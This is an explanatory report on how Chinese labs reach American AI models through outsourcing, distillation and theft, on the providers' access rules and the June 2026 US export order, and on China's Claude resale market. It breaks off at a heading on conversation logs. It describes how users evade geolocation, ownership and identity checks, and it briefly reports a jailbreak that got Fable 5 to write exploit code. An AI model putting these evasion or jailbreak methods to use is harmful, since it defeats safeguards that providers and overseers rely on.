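# Chinese Labs' Access to American AI Models: Outsourcing, Distillation and Theft

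## What can pass from one AI developer to another, and how

American companies make the most capable AI models and mostly refuse to sell them to Chinese companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, as Gordon reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). The abilities of those models can still reach Chinese developers in three ways. A company can have an American model do some of its work, such as writing code (outsourcing). It can train its own model on the American model's answers (distillation). An insider or a hacker can also take the model itself, or secrets about how it was made (theft). In April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged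 in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

### Models, weights and APIs

A large language model is software that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from a shop. Anyone with the file and enough AI chips can run the model without asking its developer.

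Some developers publish their models' weights and others keep them private. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, from models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through an API. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends a request to the provider (the company that runs the model) and gets an answer back. The weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can log each request, charge for it, refuse it or close the account. Nobody has this control over a model that people have already downloaded.

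A coding agent is a model with tools that let it read and change the files of a software project, run the program, read the error message and try again, often for many steps without human intervention. Anthropic's Claude Code is the one that comes up most often in the Chinese cases.

Before answering, a recent model usually writes out its working, known as the reasoning trace or chain of thought, in which it restates the problem, tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. Safety researchers read these traces to catch dangerous or rule-breaking plans, as Mills explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains that rival developers want traces because a model trained on them learns how to break a problem into parts as well as what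 to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic give customers of some of their models only a summary of the trace, partly to keep the full text from competitors.

### How developers train a model

Training goes in stages, and a rival's model is of more use at some of them than at others.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned a lot about language, facts and code, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce three more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web.

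In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests, pairs each with a good answer, and trains the model to produce that answer when it gets the request. The training method is still next-token prediction, applied to different text.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times without being given the answer. Each attempt gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For a coding task, the score can come from running the model's code against a set of tests. A legal memo has no such test, so developers use a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They can build one from human judgements about which of two answers is better, or give an existing model a list of criteria to score against.

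A rival's API is little help with pretraining because a run takes many trillions of tokens. By Gordon's figures, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in June 2026, so one trillion would have cost $50 million. The later stages of training need far less text, but it must be much better. A strong model can write the answers for supervised fine-tuning, create the tasks for reinforcement learning and grade the attempts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of harvesting Claude's answers or having it generate training tasks. It added that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, using it as a reward model. Training on these grades also counts as distillation because they are outputs of Claude, even if the student model is never trained on a sentence that Claude wrote.

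### Outsourcing, distillation and theft

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese lab has a training script that crashes after six hours. She gives it to an American coding agent, which finds the fault, fixes it and runs the script again. The lab now has a working script, but not the ability that produced the repair. If the provider closes the account, the lab keeps the script, but the engineer has to find the next bug herself. The gain can still be considerable, because the lab may use the script to build its next model. That model would benefit from the better engineering, but it would not acquire a copy of the American model's skill.

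Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, allege that the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software work, including generating, analysing and refining code. The allegation appears in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

For distillation, suppose instead that the lab writes 10,000 hard mathematics problems, sends each one to the American model and stores the worked answers. Then it fine-tunes its own model on the pairs. The American model is the teacher here and the lab's model the student. The materials are cheap. If an answer runs to 2,000 tokens, the whole set is 20 million tokens, and at the Fable 5 price the answers cost $1,000. (Good problems may well cost more than that. Libon and colleagues treat the supply of suitable prompts as a separate limit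 on a distiller, because an attacker cannot simply acquire new ones on demand.)

The lab ends up with some of the teacher's skill at that sort of problem, stored in the student's own weights, where a ban cannot remove it. But the student learns only what the questions drew out, and what it learns is only as current as the answers the lab collected. When the provider releases a better teacher, the lab needs access again. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, relied on this weakness when he argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection methods improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His argument seems right about keeping pace with the frontier but less convincing about skills already in the weights, which do not fade when the provider improves its detection.

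Theft does not require querying the model. An employee copies files to a private account, or a hacker breaks into the servers. If the files are the weights, the thief has the whole model, with all its capabilities intact, and can run it, retrain it or remove its refusals for as long as he has the chips, which American export limits make harder to get in China. But the weights alone do not show him how to make the next model. He is in roughly the same position as anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can replicate the model.

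Training code, data mixtures and designs for computing systems are worth stealing even without a working model, because they can help with every later model until they become outdated. A 2024 Justice Department indictment charged a former Google software engineer with stealing AI trade secrets, rather than a finished model, and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

Gordon reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, to anyone outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it, and that Anthropic responded by suspending both for all users. A company that relied on Fable 5 for coding lost that help immediately. A company that had trained a student model on Fable 5's answers would still have had that model, and someone who had stolen Fable 5's weights could have kept running it.

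In practice, outsourcing and distillation overlap. When a coding agent repairs a script, the session leaves a record of every step the agent took, and a lab that saves such records has training data whether or not it set out to collect any. The provider receives the same requests in either case and has to guess their purpose. The American agencies accuse MiniMax of both doing its software work in Claude Code and distilling from it.

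### Distillation as ordinary practice

Distillation also has legitimate uses. Libon and colleagues trace it to 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, who trained a small model to imitate a larger one. A developer that has spent heavily on a large model can train a small one on its outputs and sell a faster, cheaper product. Anthropic, in the same post where it accuses the Chinese labs, calls the method legitimate and says that frontier labs routinely apply it to their own models. The American agencies also accept it as a useful research technique.

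Labs also distil between companies with permission. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published several small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. R1's licence lets anyone else train models on its answers too. The dispute is about distillation that the teacher model's provider forbids, which providers call "illicit" distillation or a "distillation attack". "Unauthorised distillation" is a plainer name, since it differs from the distillation labs do with their own models only in lacking permission.

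### The companies

Anthropic, in San Francisco, makes the Claude models and Claude Code. It has supplied much of the public evidence about Chinese use of American models, and it competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous with R1. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. MiniMax, in Shanghai, names its main models with an M and a number. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has been listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas since January 2026. StepFun, also in Shanghai, makes the Step models. Xiaomi is best known for phones and cars, but in June 2026 one of its models was among the four most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies'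 models. The September advisory accuses all of these companies except Xiaomi.

### The gap in late 2026

By one measure, the best Chinese models are about three months behind the leading American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

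The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Earlier Chinese releases had similar lags, 130 days for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so the best Chinese model is well ahead among models that anyone may download. Raschka's comparison excludes Chinese models with closed weights.

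Other measures give a wider gap, and its size depends a good deal on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its own index. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, Gordon reports. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, by design or by accident, and raise the scores of models trained on them. If so, three months is nearer the low end of the plausible range than the middle.

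The lag has also varied by skill. The best open-weight model on hacking and related tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on cyber tests run by the British and American governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Moonshot has since replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro, so the July score does not describe Moonshot's current model.

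All of these comparisons use publicly available models, and the American labs have better ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and her sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. One of these, a research version of Claude, helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its top model Mythos, and said that it had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, so the gap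 between the two countries' public models is an uncertain guide to the gap between their private ones.

No outsider, in any country, can send requests to a model that its developer does not offer to customers, even through false accounts. Outsiders therefore cannot outsource work to such a model or distil from it directly, so they would have to steal it. Some of its capabilities may still reach them legally later, because the labs distil their own strongest models into the ones they sell.

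## Who may use American models: bans by place, owner and purpose

American companies set conditions on the models they sell, based on where the customer is, who owns the customer, and what the customer does with the answers. A Beijing lab that trains its own models breaks all three kinds of condition when it uses Claude. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or a student in Shanghai may break only one. Providers detect each kind of violation differently.

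### Rules about place

The simplest restriction is a list of countries. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Afghanistan and Burundi but not China, and OpenAI may block or suspend accounts used from unlisted countries. The restriction depends on the user's location, not nationality. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a Chinese citizen living in Paris can open an account, but a French customer may have trouble logging in while visiting Shanghai. Google's list for its Gemini API also omits mainland China.

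At first OpenAI enforced its list loosely, but in June 2024 it emailed developers in China to say it would block API traffic from unsupported places starting on 9 July. Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies quickly offered to move those developers onto their own models. Microsoft said eligible customers in China could keep using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

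A Chinese company can get around a country-based ban by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) reports that companies from restricted regions were doing this to keep using Claude, and announces a rule against it. Anthropic now bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from a country where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such countries. The Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the rule could affect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

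Suppose a Chinese e-commerce group wholly owns a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 80% of a software firm in Singapore. The firm has a real office there, local phone numbers and a card from a local bank, and Anthropic sells in Singapore. Before September 2025, the firm could honestly meet the location requirement. Under the new rule it may not use Claude, whatever its engineers' nationality, because a group headquartered in China indirectly owns 80% of it.

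Other cases are less clear, because Anthropic's announcement gives no method for counting indirect stakes. If the group owned 60% of the holding company and the holding company owned 60% of the Singapore firm, multiplying the stakes would give the group 36%, well under the limit. But the firm would still count as Chinese-owned if Anthropic followed the majority owner at each step. The US Treasury does this under its similar 50% rule for companies under sanctions. The more general wording about "control" also allows Anthropic to refuse a firm in which a Chinese parent holds 45% of the shares but most of the votes.

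### Rules about purpose

Rules about purpose apply to American customers too. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid customers from reselling Claude without approval, or helping anyone else do either of these things. OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products, with some exceptions. Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid using the service to develop competing models.

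Anthropic's wording is the broadest. If a start-up in Ohio has a coding agent build the website for a new chatbot, the website is part of a competing product, so Anthropic's terms seem to forbid using Claude Code for it. The OpenAI and Google terms probably allow the same work, because a website is not an AI model. But if a lab has the agent write a script for training a rival model, all three companies can plausibly object, because the lab is using the script to develop a competing model, even if it never trains anything on the agent's answers. On that reading, the terms cover a good deal of outsourcing as well as distillation.

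But these terms give the provider rather weak contractual remedies. They bind only the customer who accepted them, not someone who later obtains a file of Claude's answers from that customer. Anthropic's terms also limit the damages either side can recover to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for claims involving third parties. Read literally, this means a company that distilled Claude with $1,000 of queries would owe Anthropic at most $1,000, though a court might refuse to apply the limit to deliberate wrongdoing. The provider's practical remedy is therefore to stop serving the customer.

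### How a provider enforces its rules

Anthropic requires a phone number at sign-up and can look up the country of the network address a request comes from. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around the address check by routing traffic through a server in another country, so the provider sees the server's address instead of the user's. People in China can also get foreign phone numbers. These checks provide some evidence of a user's location but almost none of ownership or purpose.

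In April 2026, Anthropic began requiring some users to prove who they are, and some worried about what would happen to their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic asks for proof only in certain cases, such as when a user wants particular capabilities or during what it calls routine integrity checks. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images.

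A passport identifies a person but does not show where she is or who employs her. The Singapore firm in the example could give a genuine registration number. To find the Chinese group behind it, Anthropic would have to look up the firm's shareholders in Singapore, find the holding company, and then look up that company's shareholders in Hong Kong. An ownership rule is weakest at this step, and it fails altogether when an employee uses a personal account for work.

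Providers also use payment details to judge where a customer is. According to Anthropic's *Why was my card declined?*, a card's billing address and country of origin must match and both be on Anthropic's list. Anthropic does not take PayPal. OpenAI requires a card from a bank in a supported region. These rules stop someone whose only card comes from a bank in Chengdu, but not a foreign subsidiary with a real office and bank card in a supported country.

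The provider's main chance to enforce a rule about purpose comes after the account is open, when it can watch the traffic for unusual volumes or for many accounts sending similar requests. But the same requests can have innocent or forbidden purposes. Five hundred hard mathematics problems might come from a tutoring company, researchers testing Claude or a lab collecting training data. The lab can also spread its requests over many accounts so that none stands out.

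Anthropic closes or suspends an account when it decides that the customer has broken the rules, and its commercial terms require only that it "reasonably believes" there has been a violation. The WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* says users in China often report losing their accounts without warning. Anthropic appears to be stricter than OpenAI. WIRED found that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account if they use a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign means of payment, but Anthropic has suspended people who took the same precautions. Users who think Anthropic has made a mistake can submit an appeal form. They can also try to open another account, if they can get through the sign-up checks again.

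Cloud companies also sell access to American models. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, where customers fill in a form about their intended use. The customer's AWS account and billing address must also be in a supported country, according to AWS's *How do I enable access to Anthropic Claude models on Amazon Bedrock?*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's ownership rule covers customers who use Claude through cloud companies. But Amazon deals directly with its customers, so enforcing the rule depends partly on what Amazon knows about who owns them and how thoroughly it checks. The Financial Times has reported that ByteDance and Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, got around Anthropic's ban through cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries or VPNs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

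### Anthropic's cut-offs of Windsurf and OpenAI

Anthropic has also turned away American customers. In June 2025 it cut off nearly all of the direct Claude capacity of Windsurf, a Californian start-up that sold a coding tool, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said that his company had wanted to pay for the full capacity, and he complained about the short notice. (OpenAI never did buy Windsurf.)

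That August Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Its spokesman said OpenAI's technical staff had violated the terms of service by using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI answered that AI companies routinely test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety, and noted that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

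The two sides were partly talking about different uses. One was comparing Claude's code with GPT's, which is ordinary testing, and the other was having Claude write code for GPT's developers, which is outsourcing. Both may have taken place. The dispute shows that a rule about purpose can cause trouble even when the provider knows who the customer is.

### The American order of June 2026

Until June 2026 the companies set these restrictions themselves. Then the US government briefly imposed a much broader one on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards against use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

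Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

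The order classified users differently from Anthropic's ownership rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations treat US citizens, lawful US residents and companies incorporated in the US as domestic. The order therefore barred a French engineer in Paris from using Fable 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. A Delaware company wholly owned by Alibaba would have counted as American under the same definition, although Anthropic's rule already excluded it.

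Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had introduced identity checks only two months earlier and applied them in a minority of cases.

The reasons for the order are still disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic called this a minor breach. Every other model it tested on the same exploit task succeeded, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had dismissed the government's warning and refused to fix the problem.

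Concerns about Chinese access may also have contributed to the controls. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one person familiar with the matter who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. A single anonymous source is weak evidence. The legal text does not settle the matter either, because the Commerce Department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality.

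It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code, the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes. The government could reply that distillation makes access nearly as good as a release, but the essay points out that the rules already exclude a program's "object code", the version a computer runs, from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source. The essay's objection seems sound, since a distiller never obtains the original model's weights. At least one company sued over the order, on 23 June.

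The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

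In return, Anthropic promised to find and address security risks on its own initiative, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The ban on Chinese-owned companies remained because it was Anthropic's own rule, separate from the order.

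In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Other providers therefore had reason to think they could face similar action.

### Are the restrictions worth their cost?

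Anthropic defends its ownership rule mainly on security grounds. It argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, even if they operate from Singapore. Anthropic says such a customer might use Claude to build something that ends up serving the Chinese military, or distil Claude to compete with American companies around the world. Anthropic itself stands to gain from limiting that competition.

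Security is a much stronger reason to block a company from using a model that can find serious software flaws than to block it from getting help with, say, a mobile game's scoring system. A ban on the whole company blocks both. This is crude, but the alternative is for providers to judge each request by its purpose, which they do badly.

Refusing to sell a model also achieves little unless it is better than what the customer can get elsewhere. Claude seems to be better for coding. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED in 2026 that they preferred it to Chinese models for generating code.

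The direct cost of the ownership rule to Anthropic appears to be only a few per cent of its sales. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder, at a time when the company's sales were running at a little over $5 billion a year.

Critics have a better argument when they say that bans push customers towards Chinese models. After the June order, Zhipu promised customers AI that would not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Gordon reports that its shares rose by more than 30% in a day, though Zhipu had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, which may explain the rise as much as the order does. He adds that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week before his article. But the order came only on the Friday evening of that week, so the figures mostly reflect earlier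 usage. The models' popularity is more likely due to price. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, about a fourteenth of the price of Fable 5.

Still, the order gave customers outside China a new reason to consider other suppliers. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon interviewed, expected governments and companies to explore alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models, until Washington explained how it would decide which models to restrict. An order like this can remove a Seoul bank's software overnight because its staff are Korean, whereas a rule against Chinese owners poses little risk to the bank. On this point, the case against the June order is much stronger than the case against Anthropic's ownership rule.

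The restrictions also affect people who have nothing to do with a rival lab or an army. A student in Shanghai cannot legitimately buy Claude, and a Singaporean programmer loses access at work if a Chinese group buys her employer. Large companies can use their foreign offices and lawyers to look for a way around the restrictions. Individuals have neither, but they can pay someone else to find one. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that blocking rarely stops determined users, but raises the cost of access and so creates a profitable market for anyone who can lower it.

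## The resale market for Claude in China

Most sellers in this market are transfer stations (*zhongzhuanzhan*), resellers with servers outside China that pass their customers' requests to Claude through accounts registered abroad. Qian investigated the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026 and found it operating openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, with professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among its customers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers still advertising on the same sites six months later.

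A year earlier, Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* had described a trade centred on Taobao shops. Coding agents have since made price matter as much as access, because they use far more tokens than chatbots. One software founder can spend more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a month on tokens, according to *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

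### How a request reaches Claude

Suppose a developer in Chengdu asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Her software sends the request to the station's server, in Singapore for example, instead of to Anthropic. The station picks an account from its pool and forwards the request as if the account holder had written it. It then passes Claude's answer back to her and deducts the cost from her balance, which she prepaid in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Anthropic sees an account in a country where it sells Claude and the address of a server there, but nothing that identifies the developer.

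OpenRouter works in much the same way, but it has agreements with the providers, which transfer stations lack. Transfer stations also break Chinese law if they skip the registration it requires of AI services. Qian says most skip it without being punished, though the risk grows with the size of the business. 华尔街见闻 reports that Shanghai police detained one operator in 2026 and later released him on bail.

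### Where the accounts come from

Specialists provide the steady supply of accounts that a station needs. Account merchants register Claude accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers and payment cards from different kinds of supplier. Some reuse email addresses left over from cryptocurrency ventures, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). Other businesses combine hundreds of accounts into a pool and rent it to stations. Lenhard's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) reports that these pools also include access taken from apps built on American models, citing a Chinese forum where operators discuss their methods.

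Identity brokers get accounts past the passport and selfie checks. Some use AI to fake the documents and faces. Qian writes that others send agents to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit real people who will pass the check in person. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so it is less certain than her account of prices. There is a precedent, however, in the brokers in Cambodia and Kenya who sold iris scans for the Worldcoin cryptocurrency project for under $30 each. Someone may later use a face scan sold this way to open a bank account.

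Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic closes a station's accounts, the account merchants and customers remain. Qian says the suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Anthropic's spokesman told WIRED that the company detects and disrupts proxy networks as well as individual accounts. IANS reports that resellers have responded by setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States and using them to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service.

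Chinese AI labs also buy access through the proxies, according to Anthropic and the NSA, CISA and FBI. Qian complains that American descriptions of distillation treat the proxies as if the labs designed them for themselves, when most of the market serves ordinary users. Anthropic's February post does describe them as commercial services, so she somewhat overstates the disagreement. But her point matters when counting fraudulent accounts, because twenty thousand accounts behind one network may carry a lab's requests mixed with those of thousands of students and programmers.

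### How Claude gets so cheap

Stations quote prices in yuan per dollar of official usage. The usual price in Qian's investigation was one yuan for Claude usage that Anthropic would sell for $1. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 cents, a discount of 86%. Qian says discounts generally range from 70 to 90%.

Some offers go lower. 华尔街见闻 found a station charging 0.18 yuan per dollar. Lenhard found a package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $61, which is a discount of 98%. (His page gives the rate as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent, which would be a terrible deal. The figures work out to 0.13 yuan for each dollar of usage.)

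Shared subscriptions explain part of the discount. Anthropic's Max plan costs a flat $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more usage from it than $200 would buy through the API. If a station buys one plan, resells usage that would cost $2,000 through the API, and charges one yuan per dollar of usage, it takes in 2,000 yuan, about $286, and makes $86. If Anthropic closes the account halfway through the month, the station has sold only $1,000 of usage, for $143, and loses $57.

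The station in this example breaks even at $1,400 of usage per plan. If it charged 0.18 yuan per dollar of usage, it would need nearly $7,800, so shared subscriptions alone probably do not explain the lowest prices. Closing accounts early does some good even when the station survives, because each closure raises the price it has to charge.

Other supplies cost even less. Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of free credit, and merchants collect it by registering accounts in bulk. The credit sells for five yuan at one yuan per dollar, so merchants profit only if a new account, including the phone number, costs less than that. 华尔街见闻 reports that some employees of large technology companies get cheap or unlimited tokens at work and quietly resell them. Accounts opened with stolen credit cards cost the station almost nothing. Qian could not establish how much of the supply is stolen.

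Stations also profit from credit that customers buy and never use. An industry source told 华尔街见闻 that 90% of people who buy a 199-yuan package do not finish it. Some operators disappear with their customers' balances.

A low price per token can still lead to a high bill. A coding agent resends much of the same text with every step, and providers charge much less for recently processed text that is still in a cache. When a station moves a customer to another account, the customer loses the cache and pays the full rate again. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, losing the cache makes that text ten times as expensive, which more than cancels an 86% discount. Some stations may do this on purpose, but Qian notes that an outsider can hardly tell this from the ordinary rotation of accounts.

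Chinese developers call the business model "one fish, three meals" because resellers make money in three ways. They resell cheap access, substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered, and sell records of customers' conversations.

### What the CISPA audit found

A customer cannot see which model a station calls. Someone who requests Claude Opus may get an answer labeled "Opus" that came from Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet or Haiku, or from a Chinese model such as GLM or Qwen. Programmers complain of answers that seem dumbed down, but a bad answer doesn't prove that the station switched models, because the real Opus also gives bad answers sometimes.

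*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared resold models with the originals. The team, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, searched the published code of academic papers for resale services and found 17, used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

The team tested only three of the services in depth. They bought access to eight models from each, all in the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Between September and December 2025, they put the same questions to the official and resold versions and averaged the scores over three runs. None of the models was Claude, so the audit shows how resellers behave but gives no failure rate for Claude.

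Accuracy dropped most on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of them correctly through Google's API and about 37% through the three resellers. On a set of legal questions, the resold version scored 40 to 43 points below the official one.

The audit does not support Qian's use of the medical score as an example of model swapping across 17 services. The team also "fingerprinted" each model by comparing its answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. At all three services, the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers called the real model but turned off or shortened its reasoning to save money.

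The fingerprints of 11 of the 24 offers did not match the advertised model. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. But both offers scored only two to eight points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, far better than GLM-4-9B could do. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the services used a different model for only some requests. In four other cases, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller has little reason to make that substitution. Still, the method was right 96% of the time on known models, so errors are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.

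The team found no relationship between an offer's price and its loss of accuracy, but 24 offers are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The only figure for Claude is rougher. A partner in a website that tests transfer stations told 华尔街见闻 that about 60% of the Claude offers it had checked were diluted, the highest rate of any model. This figure may well be too high for the whole market, since people are more likely to test a station they already distrust, and the site benefits from that distrust.

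Resellers are harder to catch when they swap the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for estimating, from the answers alone, what share of requests a reseller sends to a weaker model, and how many test questions a buyer needs. If a reseller swaps one request in ten at random, a buyer who sends 20 test questions has a 12% chance of getting the real model every time, and if she gets a substitute, she still has to recognise it.

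A lab that trains on resold answers has the same problem. It may pay for Claude's solutions to hard programming tasks but receive Qwen's, and so train its own model to imitate one it could have downloaded for free. If the reseller has cut the reasoning short, the answers come from Claude but are worse than they should be. The lab can run tests to filter out bad code, whichever model wrote it, but it can't filter out bad legal or medical answers this way.

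### The trade in conversation logs

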